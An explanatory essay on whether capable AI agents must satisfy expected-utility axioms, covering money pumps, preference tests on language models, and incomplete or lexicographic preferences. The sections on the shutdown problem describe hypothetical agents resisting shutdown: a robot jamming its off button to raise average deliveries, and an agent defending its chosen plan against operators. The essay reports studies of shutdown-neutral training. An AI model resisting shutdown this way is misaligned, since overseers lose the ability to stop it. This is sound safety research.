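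Maurice could also resolve in advance to refuse every offer, and stick to it. Gustafsson thinks this kind of resolve runs into problems when spelled out in detail. One drawback is that when the final offer comes, Maurice has to refuse home in favour of Rome, although he prefers home. That may be a good reason to call his preferences irrational, but it is a weaker reason to expect machines to have different preferences, since an engineer could build a machine that follows its plan regardless.

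Another objection is that money-pump arguments would also count against agents that satisfy the axioms, because an infinite series of offers can exploit even an expected utility maximiser. Gustafsson answers that such an agent avoids the loss if it looks ahead.

### The missing theorem

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove the general case: any agent that can't be modelled as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. No theorem says this. The results that people usually cite establish something else:

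- The VNM, Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker theorems connect axioms to expected utility. None of them mentions exploitation or loss.
- Dutch book theorems show that if an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. They restrict its beliefs but not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns an agent that has to choose a policy without knowing its circumstances. A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes from the start that the agent has complete and transitive preferences.

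A more modest theorem is easy to prove. Suppose an agent can name a price for moving from any situation to any other, with a negative price if it would need compensation, and that no round trip earns a trader a profit. If the agent would pay to move from the first situation to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand compensation to go back to the first, or the trader would profit from the round trip. This rules out preferences like Maurice's, but it doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move, which is close to assuming completeness.

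Ruling out cycles is also not enough to establish transitivity. Someone faced with a long row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, might be indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefer the first cup to the last. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle of strict preferences. A trader could move them along the row by swaps they don't mind and then charge them to return to the start, but they could refuse those swaps without going against their preferences.

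The largest gap in the argument concerns completeness. An agent that can't compare some options can escape the money pump against incompleteness by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The usual money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so if completeness is in doubt, those arguments are too.

Some of the dispute is about wording. Defenders of the phrase "coherence theorem" reply that no plain-English description of a theorem lists every assumption. They also agree with the critics on most of the mathematics, including that one can model an agent as an expected utility maximiser if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. The remaining question is why an AI system would have such preferences, which money pumps alone can't explain.

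### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

There is no money pump against agents that violate continuity. A delivery robot might prefer being late for certain to running any risk of losing the parcel, but still be willing to pay a one-cent toll to be on time instead of late. It would pay that cent to remove a 10% risk of loss, and the same cent to remove a risk of one in a billion. Paying to remove such a tiny risk is odd, but the robot gets a little safety for its money, so the trade isn't a guaranteed loss. A modeller can still assume continuity for convenience, or use a theory that does without it and predicts less.

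Even where money pumps exist, a capable agent may have little reason to guard against them. A violation does the agent no harm until someone exploits it, which requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences and controls the goods. Most real exploitation uses other methods, which also work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with.

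Companies seem to survive with cyclic preferences. Competition between them is fierce, but it has not driven out majority voting, which can produce such preferences. Suppose a board of three is choosing between plans X, Y and Z by majority vote. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

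Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utility exactly becomes intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, though the agent can approximate it. Developers who work on removing inconsistencies have less time to improve the agent in other ways, such as teaching it about the stock market. An agent with cyclic preferences may not even want a consistent successor. If Maurice built an assistant to book his holidays and gave it a consistent ranking, the assistant would lack at least one of his preferences. If it ranked Rome above home while Maurice preferred home, it would pay to swap home for Rome, which he would consider worse.

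Nobody has measured these drawbacks and benefits, so it is hard to know which are larger for a given machine. It still seems reasonable to predict that developers and competition will push agents towards the axioms in situations that arise often and where somebody can gain from the agents' mistakes. For example, developers have much more reason to prevent cycles in a program's share trades than in a chatbot's views on holidays.

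The prediction that capable agents will satisfy the axioms also rules out little behaviour by itself. As the previous section noted, a modeller who can describe outcomes as finely as they like can make almost any behaviour look consistent, in the extreme case by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. To predict what an advanced system will do, the modeller has to limit the utility functions it might have, perhaps by studying how training shapes goals or by assuming that goals are fairly simple. Those limits may contribute more to the prediction than the axioms do.

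### Other stable kinds of mind

In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Salamon suggests that minds may have several possible forms to end up in as they improve, whereas the exploitation argument implies that they all become VNM agents. By "VNM-agent" she means an entity that permanently maximises a fixed utility function, which is a stronger sense than the theorem's. People and language models sometimes act like this, but perhaps only because they know the theory and imitate it. Other simple mathematical patterns might reinforce themselves just as well, so that minds that imitate them get better at imitating them for a while.

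Her tentative example, which she credits to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, is an economy. In a hypothetical town, half the wealth belongs to people who fear floods and would otherwise pay for a library, and the other half belongs to people who want a theatre. If a flood is possible, the first group spends its money on sandbags, and if the weather then stays dry, the town builds the theatre. If no flood is possible, the first group keeps its money and can compete for the library. The town's collective preference in dry weather therefore depends on whether a flood was possible. This violates independence, yet economies still grow more powerful over time.

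Salamon admits she can't explain how an economy protects itself against armies and thieves, but says she can't explain how a VNM agent stops new goals from taking over parts of its mind either. One reader objected that agents who care only about the distant future will shape it more than agents with other concerns, all else being equal. Salamon replied that such agents might do best by creating minds unlike themselves. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because it wouldn't have to supervise them as closely. Neither side has a proof, so Salamon's suggestion is mainly a reason to look for other examples.

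### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models make it possible to test the prediction on real systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. For a choice between $x$ and $y$, what matters is the gap between the two means relative to their combined spread:

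$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. It is 50% when the means are equal, and about 84% when the mean for $x$ is higher by an amount equal to the denominator.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles a quarter of the time. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the question gave no odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average for the individual candidates. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

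These results fit the prediction that capable agents become more consistent, but exploitation is unlikely to be the cause, since developers don't usually train language models by offering them money pumps. The results are also weak evidence about completeness, because Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for it. An indifferent agent satisfies completeness without being decisive, and an agent that can't compare two options still has to answer A or B.

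Pooling the answers may hide inconsistency too. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing, which makes 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, this gave 60 sets of choices. They found that:

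- 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, in the sense that the model chose as the ranking implies at least half the time for every pair. Random preferences would do so about once in 400 sets.
- Only 8 sets fitted a ranking when the threshold was 90%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of them.
- 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, as if the model picked one of several consistent rankings each time. A board that let a random member decide each vote would behave like this. With Alice, Bob and Carol, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two times in three, which fits no single ranking.

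Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all levels and both orders, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Since Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the two orders, the models they tested may be less consistent on individual questions than the fitted utilities suggest.

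Earlier, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reported that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations came from versions trained to converse or follow instructions.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a subset of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes differently. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, should also prefer the improved A to B, so it should never choose a statement less often as the statement improves.

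| Model | Comparisons in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, the results don't fit well with the idea that consistency simply grows with scale. The mid-sized model did best, and letting the smallest model reason before answering improved consistency more than switching to a larger model would have.

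### Testing all four axioms

Reasoning also helped in a test of the full set of VNM axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave models questions for each one:

- For completeness, they asked the same question in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted a change of answer as a violation.
- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options and looked for cycles.
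- For continuity, they offered a certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch only once.
- For independence, they checked whether a model that preferred one lottery to another still did so after they mixed both with the same third lottery.

In every model family that Tak and colleagues tested, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But the questions on continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and can do the arithmetic will pass, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction. One independence question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Almost any agent that prefers more money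 to less would choose correctly there, including many that violate independence elsewhere.

It is also unclear how a model's written reasoning relates to its choice. When Tak and colleagues offered the small model Qwen3-4B either $20 or $30, it reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and so should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30, which was sensible but isn't explained by its written reasoning.

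### Two conditions called independence

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve preferred higher returns and lower risk, and their preferences were largely transitive once Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options. The models did much worse on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires the odds of choosing one portfolio over another to stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added.

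Scores for four of the models show the range, where 1 is perfect. In the middle column, the model had to choose between two identical portfolios and should have picked each label half the time.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
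| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

Buchanan and Foster say the models did worst on irrelevant alternatives, although eleven of the twelve scored lower on identical options. Favouring one of two identical portfolios costs the investor nothing, so being swayed by an irrelevant alternative matters more in practice.

These scores concern independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they do not show violations of VNM independence. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is about changes to the menu, such as showing the robot a third, worse road, while VNM independence is about changes to the lotteries themselves, such as a bridge that may close and delay the parcel on either road. A robot that judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome satisfies the first condition but violates the second. Adding a bad road to the menu never affects its choice between the other two. But it prefers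 delivering the parcel on time to delivering it late, and becomes indifferent once each option carries the same 50% chance of losing the parcel.

A model can also score low on Buchanan and Foster's measure and still satisfy the VNM axiom. Suppose a model always favours the portfolio with the higher expected utility, but adding a third option reduces the odds in that portfolio's favour from 4:1 to 2:1. The model's ranking hasn't changed, so it can still satisfy the axiom. But the formula is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log odds, so halving the odds gives a score of only 0.67. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. Their results mostly show that the strength of a model's preferences depends on the options available, while the order is more stable.

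The completeness score also differs from the VNM axiom, because it measures how reliably a model answers with one of the offered letters. Llama 3.1 (70B) scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other words. A model could score 1 and still have no real basis for comparing the portfolios.

### Making consistency a training target

A finite test also cannot cover every lottery to which the VNM axioms apply, because there are infinitely many. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends theorems designed for a finite set of choices. Suppose a model has €10 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs €1 and tea €2, it buys two coffees and four teas. When the prices are swapped, it buys four coffees and two teas. Each time it could have bought the other bundle for €8, so each purchase implies that it prefers the bundle it bought, and no utility function that values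 more of both drinks can explain both choices. The pair scores 0.8 out of 1 on a standard index of consistency. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in tests of this kind, although the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

If a model's choices pass such a test, some utility function explains all of them. Andrews therefore proposes using the size of the violations as a penalty in training. This would push a model towards consistency much more directly than waiting for traders to exploit its mistakes, though Andrews cites work showing that money pumps against language models are possible. Buchanan and Foster have already shown that training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

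As Andrews stresses, a penalty for inconsistency does not determine an agent's goal. For example, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that exchange rate is compatible with the axioms.

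## Goals without a full set of exchange rates

The axioms allow the ugly exchange rate between lives that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but they don't allow an exchange rate to be missing or infinite. An agent that violates completeness may have no rate for some pairs of goods. An agent that violates continuity may value one good so highly that no amount of another makes up for losing any of it. Some researchers want to build machines with goals like these, mainly so that people can switch them off.

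### Preferential gaps

Suppose Ines has two job offers, one in Lisbon for €50,000 a year and one in her home town, near her parents. She doesn't prefer either. The firm in Lisbon then adds €100 a year, and she still doesn't prefer either. If she had been indifferent at first, the raise would have made her prefer Lisbon, because she prefers €50,100 to €50,000 for the same job.

Ines has a preferential gap. An agent has a gap between $A$ and $B$ when neither $A \succeq B$ nor $B \succeq A$ holds, whereas for an indifferent agent both hold. A slight improvement of $A$ to $A^+$ can distinguish the two. Indifference and transitivity together imply $A^+ \succ B$, but an agent with a gap may still prefer neither. A large enough improvement can still create a preference. Ines, for example, would move to Lisbon for €90,000.

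No single utility function fits these preferences. Such a function would have to give the home-town job the same value as both Lisbon at €50,000 and Lisbon at €50,100, yet Ines prefers the higher Lisbon offer.

One forced choice can't reveal a gap in an agent's preferences, but repeated choices are more informative. An agent with a gap may reliably pick $A^+$ over $A$ but choose inconsistently between $A$ and $B$, and just as inconsistently between $A^+$ and $B$. This matters for language models because developers often train them on the choices of people who must pick the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may reverse them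 next time. They conclude that the system should allow for gaps in her preferences.

### The pump and the rule that blocks it

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose Ines holds the Lisbon offer at €50,000. A recruiter offers to swap it for the home-town job, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon. A second recruiter then offers Lisbon again at €49,900, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer her home town. She now has the original job at €100 a year less.

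Maurice wanted every trade he made, but Ines could have refused either of hers without going against a preference. She can protect herself by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up Lisbon at €50,000, she refuses it at €49,900 and keeps the home-town job.

The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she liked the home-town job even less than Lisbon at €49,900. Both jobs available after the first swap would then be worse than the one she started with, so she would refuse that swap and the rule could not trap her in the home-town job.

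Ines could also lose out by being too cautious. If the second recruiter is going to offer €50,100, an agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers will keep its €50,000 and miss the raise. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule that avoids both mistakes. The agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. It may not later switch to a plan that was already worse than some alternative. Petersen shows that an agent with gaps never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it follows this rule. The result covers agents that plan afresh at each step, reason backwards from the end or commit to a plan, and it extends to cases with uncertainty.

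The drawback is that the agent needs a memory. Imagine that two people with the same preferences are choosing between the home-town job and Lisbon at €49,900. The one who has already turned down Lisbon at €50,000 has to take the home-town job, while the other can take either. Predicting what they will do therefore requires knowing what each has already turned down, as well as their preferences and the current offers. A robot that makes millions of choices would have to store or summarise everything it has declined.

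### A set of utility functions

Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962, and economists later proved that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy the other axioms. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose the set for Ines contains two functions, one that gives more weight to her career and another that gives more to her family.

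| | Career function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, €50,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Lisbon, €50,100 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Home town | 2 | 6 |

Both functions rank the better-paid Lisbon job above the other Lisbon job, but they rank the home-town job differently, so Ines has no preference there. She has a range instead of a single exchange rate. If the functions value an hour less commuting at between €10 and €40, she will pay €5 to save an hour, refuse to pay €50, and have no preference at €25.

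Dropping completeness also makes independence harder to keep. Suppose a third job, in a town halfway between the two, scores 3.5 on both functions. A fair coin toss between Lisbon at €50,000 and the home town averages 4 on both, so Ines prefers the toss to the third job, yet she doesn't prefer either of the toss's possible outcomes to it. This violates the principle that an agent who prefers one lottery to another should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) calls this principle Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Complete preferences satisfy it, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete and the range of options is rich enough. His own theory keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

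In a related puzzle, a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the Lisbon job and which contains the home-town job, and somebody has added €100 to the left one. The left envelope offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes, which seems a good reason to choose it. But however the coin landed, Ines doesn't prefer what is in the left envelope to what is in the right one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should still prefer the left envelope. The set of functions also favours it, since the €100 raises both averages from 4 to 4.1.

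### Committees and contracts

We can also think of each function in the set as a committee member with a veto. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed this model in 2019, calling the members subagents. The committee makes a change only if no member objects. Markets behave similarly, because a trade needs the consent of both sides. An outsider can't drain such a market by trading round a cycle. But the market has no utility function over its total stock of goods, because the trades it accepts depend on who owns what.

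Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee does better by completing its preferences, and they credit the argument to the AI researcher Nate Soares. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
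| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they signed a contract in advance giving up these vetoes, they would end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their averages would rise to 2.5 and 2. The pair would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single utility maximiser might.

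If the second situation is three times as common as the first, this contract is bad for David, whose average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a random draw when the two sign, which could give David's promise a one in three chance of taking effect. The chance of anchovy then stays at 75%, and the 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Wentworth and Lorell add that if a real market has no utility function, somebody could in principle earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

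The argument requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. It also requires them to plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but point out that a designer or a training process could do the planning for an agent that doesn't plan for itself.

An agent that follows Petersen's rule doesn't need a contract. Before any offers arrive, it can see that a plan to accept both swaps is better for both John and David than a plan to refuse both. But then it may seem that the rule completes the agent's preferences too, only more slowly. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and has two answers:

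- If the agent knows which choices lie ahead, it picks freely among the acceptable plans at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.
- If options turn up that the agent hadn't thought of, the rule can force some choices between options it can't compare, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, with every pair inside a group comparable and no pair across groups. Then there are always at least as many options among which the agent can choose freely as there are groups.

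The limit doesn't apply to Ines. She can't compare Lisbon at €50,000 with her home town, but she can compare each of them with Lisbon at €90,000, so her options don't fall into separate groups.

Wentworth replied to Petersen that safety depends on what the agent actually does. On his reading, an agent that follows the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, even though they aren't. If that plan involves keeping its off switch unpressed, the agent will defend the plan against its operators. Petersen's theorems seem to refute the claim that gaps in its preferences make an agent waste resources, but they don't show that the agent stays easy to redirect after it has picked a plan.

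The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that contracts would produce a single utility maximiser in practice, and in 2025 he proposed modelling agents as coalitions. Suppose two people who each want as much cake as possible build a machine that divides ten cakes between them by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights differ, the person with the larger weight gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same total, so a tiny bribe could sway the machine. Neither person can get it to value a fair split for its own sake. They could toss a coin to decide whom the machine serves, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

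Critics replied that two agents who can merge freely should reject any merger if another would be better for both of them, and that the mergers left maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss. Maximising a weighted sum can also split a cake sensibly if each person's utility rises more slowly as they get more cake. Ngo answered that real agents can't merge freely. Few people would give a spouse complete control over their life in exchange for a promise to take their interests into account, and countries accept some inefficiency from democratic competition for the same reason. This seems to describe people and institutions well, but it is less clear that it applies to machines that can inspect each other's code. Ngo notes, though, that inspection helps little if the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

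### Gaps and the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which he defines as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. In 2024 he proved that an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterward. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and doesn't care in itself whether it tampers with the button. An agent that is indifferent between the two outcomes would leave the button alone, but a small improvement to one of them, such as an extra parcel delivered, could end its indifference. An agent with a gap between the outcomes can still lack a preference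 after such an improvement.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (histories) of the same length. He proves that under further conditions such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of being switched off after one hour and otherwise runs for two. It delivers 5 parcels in one hour or 10 in two. Jamming the off button would cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%, but would take long enough that the robot would deliver one parcel fewer either way. A robot that ignores the chance of each length would not jam the button, because it would deliver fewer parcels at both lengths.

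| | One hour | Two hours | Average number of parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Jam the button | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

A robot that maximises the average number of parcels jams the button. Thornley's robot does not, because jamming is worse for each length of history. Its histories also fall into the separate groups that Petersen's limit requires, one for each length.

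To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Simple agents that moved around a grid learned to vary the length at random and to pursue their goal well at whichever length they chose. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. They measure neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

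$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability of length $l$. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90:10 split about 0.47. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in the same length of time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to lengthen the game and collect 100. An agent that is neutral about length presses the button half the time and averages about 50 coins, yet it gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. The loss can be as large as we like, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

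Thorstad also doubts that solving the problem requires gaps in an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down might convince an agent that carrying on would do harm, or the agent might care about doing as people ask. An agent that cares about such requests is not indifferent to tampering with its shutdown button after receiving one, so Thornley's theorem doesn't apply to it. This is a fair point about the theorem, but it relies on the agent already caring about human wishes, and Thornley's proposal is for the case in which training has failed to achieve that.

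### Lexicographic goals

Benavoli and colleagues also treat the shutdown problem, but give up continuity to solve it. They want an instruction to shut down to take priority over any task, however valuable. This is a lexicographic goal. The agent compares two options on its first goal, and looks at the second goal only if they tie.

Suppose a delivery company puts safety first and parcels second. Plan X delivers a billion parcels, with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone. Plan Y delivers nothing, and its chance of an injury is lower by one in a trillion. The company has to choose plan Y, and would even if plan X delivered a billion times as many parcels. A VNM agent that considered an injury as bad as losing a billion deliveries would value the same reduction in risk at a thousandth of a delivery.

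In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner extended the VNM theorem to preferences that are complete, transitive and independent but need not satisfy continuity. The agent still maximises expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one, and the agent compares the lists in dictionary order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds an axiom, "Safety First", to describe when two numbers are enough. Under this axiom, one unsafe outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among the safe outcomes satisfy continuity, a safe outcome $x$ gets the pair $(0, u(x))$ and the unsafe outcome gets $(-1, 0)$. A plan that is 99% safe, with an average utility of 10 when it stays safe, scores $(-0.01, 9.9)$.

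Shakerinava and colleagues then extend this to decisions made one after another. They assume that past events don't affect preferences about what comes next, except for events that end the matter for good. If an event $e$ is safe and doesn't end things, and $\tau$ is whatever follows it, then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two numbers in the pair, $r(e)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(e)$ is a weight on the future. Since $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the chance of staying safe from then on, today's reward counts only to the extent that the agent avoids disaster later. If a delivery worth 10 comes before a future that scores $(-0.01, 20)$, and $\gamma$ is 1, the whole sequence scores $(-0.01, 29.9)$.

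A planner loses surprisingly little without a full set of exchange rates. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem some policy that never randomises is best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts the future on every goal, whereas the formula above doesn't discount safety. An agent that maximises deliveries subject to a cap on risk has no guarantee of such a policy, because a cap can violate independence as well as continuity.

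The bigger difficulty is that almost everything a robot does changes the risk of an injury by some tiny amount, so its second goal would hardly ever matter. A designer might tell it to ignore differences in risk below one in a million, but this can create a cycle:

| Plan | Risk of injury, per million | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 2 |
| R | 1.2 | 3 |

The robot prefers Q to P and R to Q, because it ignores the small differences in risk and compares the number of parcels. But it prefers P to R, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore. Letting the second goal affect choices in this way makes the robot as exploitable as Maurice.

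A large finite penalty is often a better solution. Suppose a robot's routes either have exactly the same risk of injury or differ by at least one in a million, and no route delivers more than 100 parcels. If the penalty for an injury is larger than 100 million parcels, the robot makes the same choices as it would by putting safety first, and it satisfies all four axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But if the robot moves to a city where the routes differ by one in a billion, the same penalty would let it accept a little more risk to deliver more parcels.

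## Goals that judge a whole lottery at once

A dispatcher who accepts any route with less than a 1% chance of loss violates independence. The dispatcher will still accept an otherwise safe route if its risk rises by half a percentage point, but will reject a route whose risk is already 0.8% if it rises by the same amount. For an expected utility maximiser, each possible outcome contributes its probability times its utility, whatever the rest of the lottery contains. Without independence, an outcome's contribution can depend on the other possible outcomes.

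### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many sensible people break the axiom. Suppose Nadia will draw one of 100 tickets. She chooses between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
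| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Like most people, Nadia picks B, because it guarantees her a million, and C, because she may well win nothing either way and C has a much bigger prize at nearly the same odds. If she were maximising expected utility, her choice of B over A would mean that

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

where the numbers in brackets are millions of dollars. Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides gives

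$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Her choice of C over D would mean that

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$$

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function for money fits both choices. The two problems differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option she picks. Independence therefore requires her to choose either A and C or B and D.

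Economists usually explain caution by assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. This can't explain Nadia's choices, because the contradiction holds for every utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that the explanation also fails to distinguish two kinds of caution. One person might take $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket. Another might value every dollar equally but want to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to assign both of them a utility function that flattens out as the amount of money increases.

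The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that that assumption has strange consequences for larger bets. Someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities, a risk function $r$ that describes how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. For a gamble with a worse outcome $x_1$ and a better outcome $x_2$, which has probability $p$, expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus $p$ times the possible gain. Buchak replaces $p$ with $r(p)$. With more outcomes, ordered from worst to best, the formula is

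$$REU(L) = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big)$$

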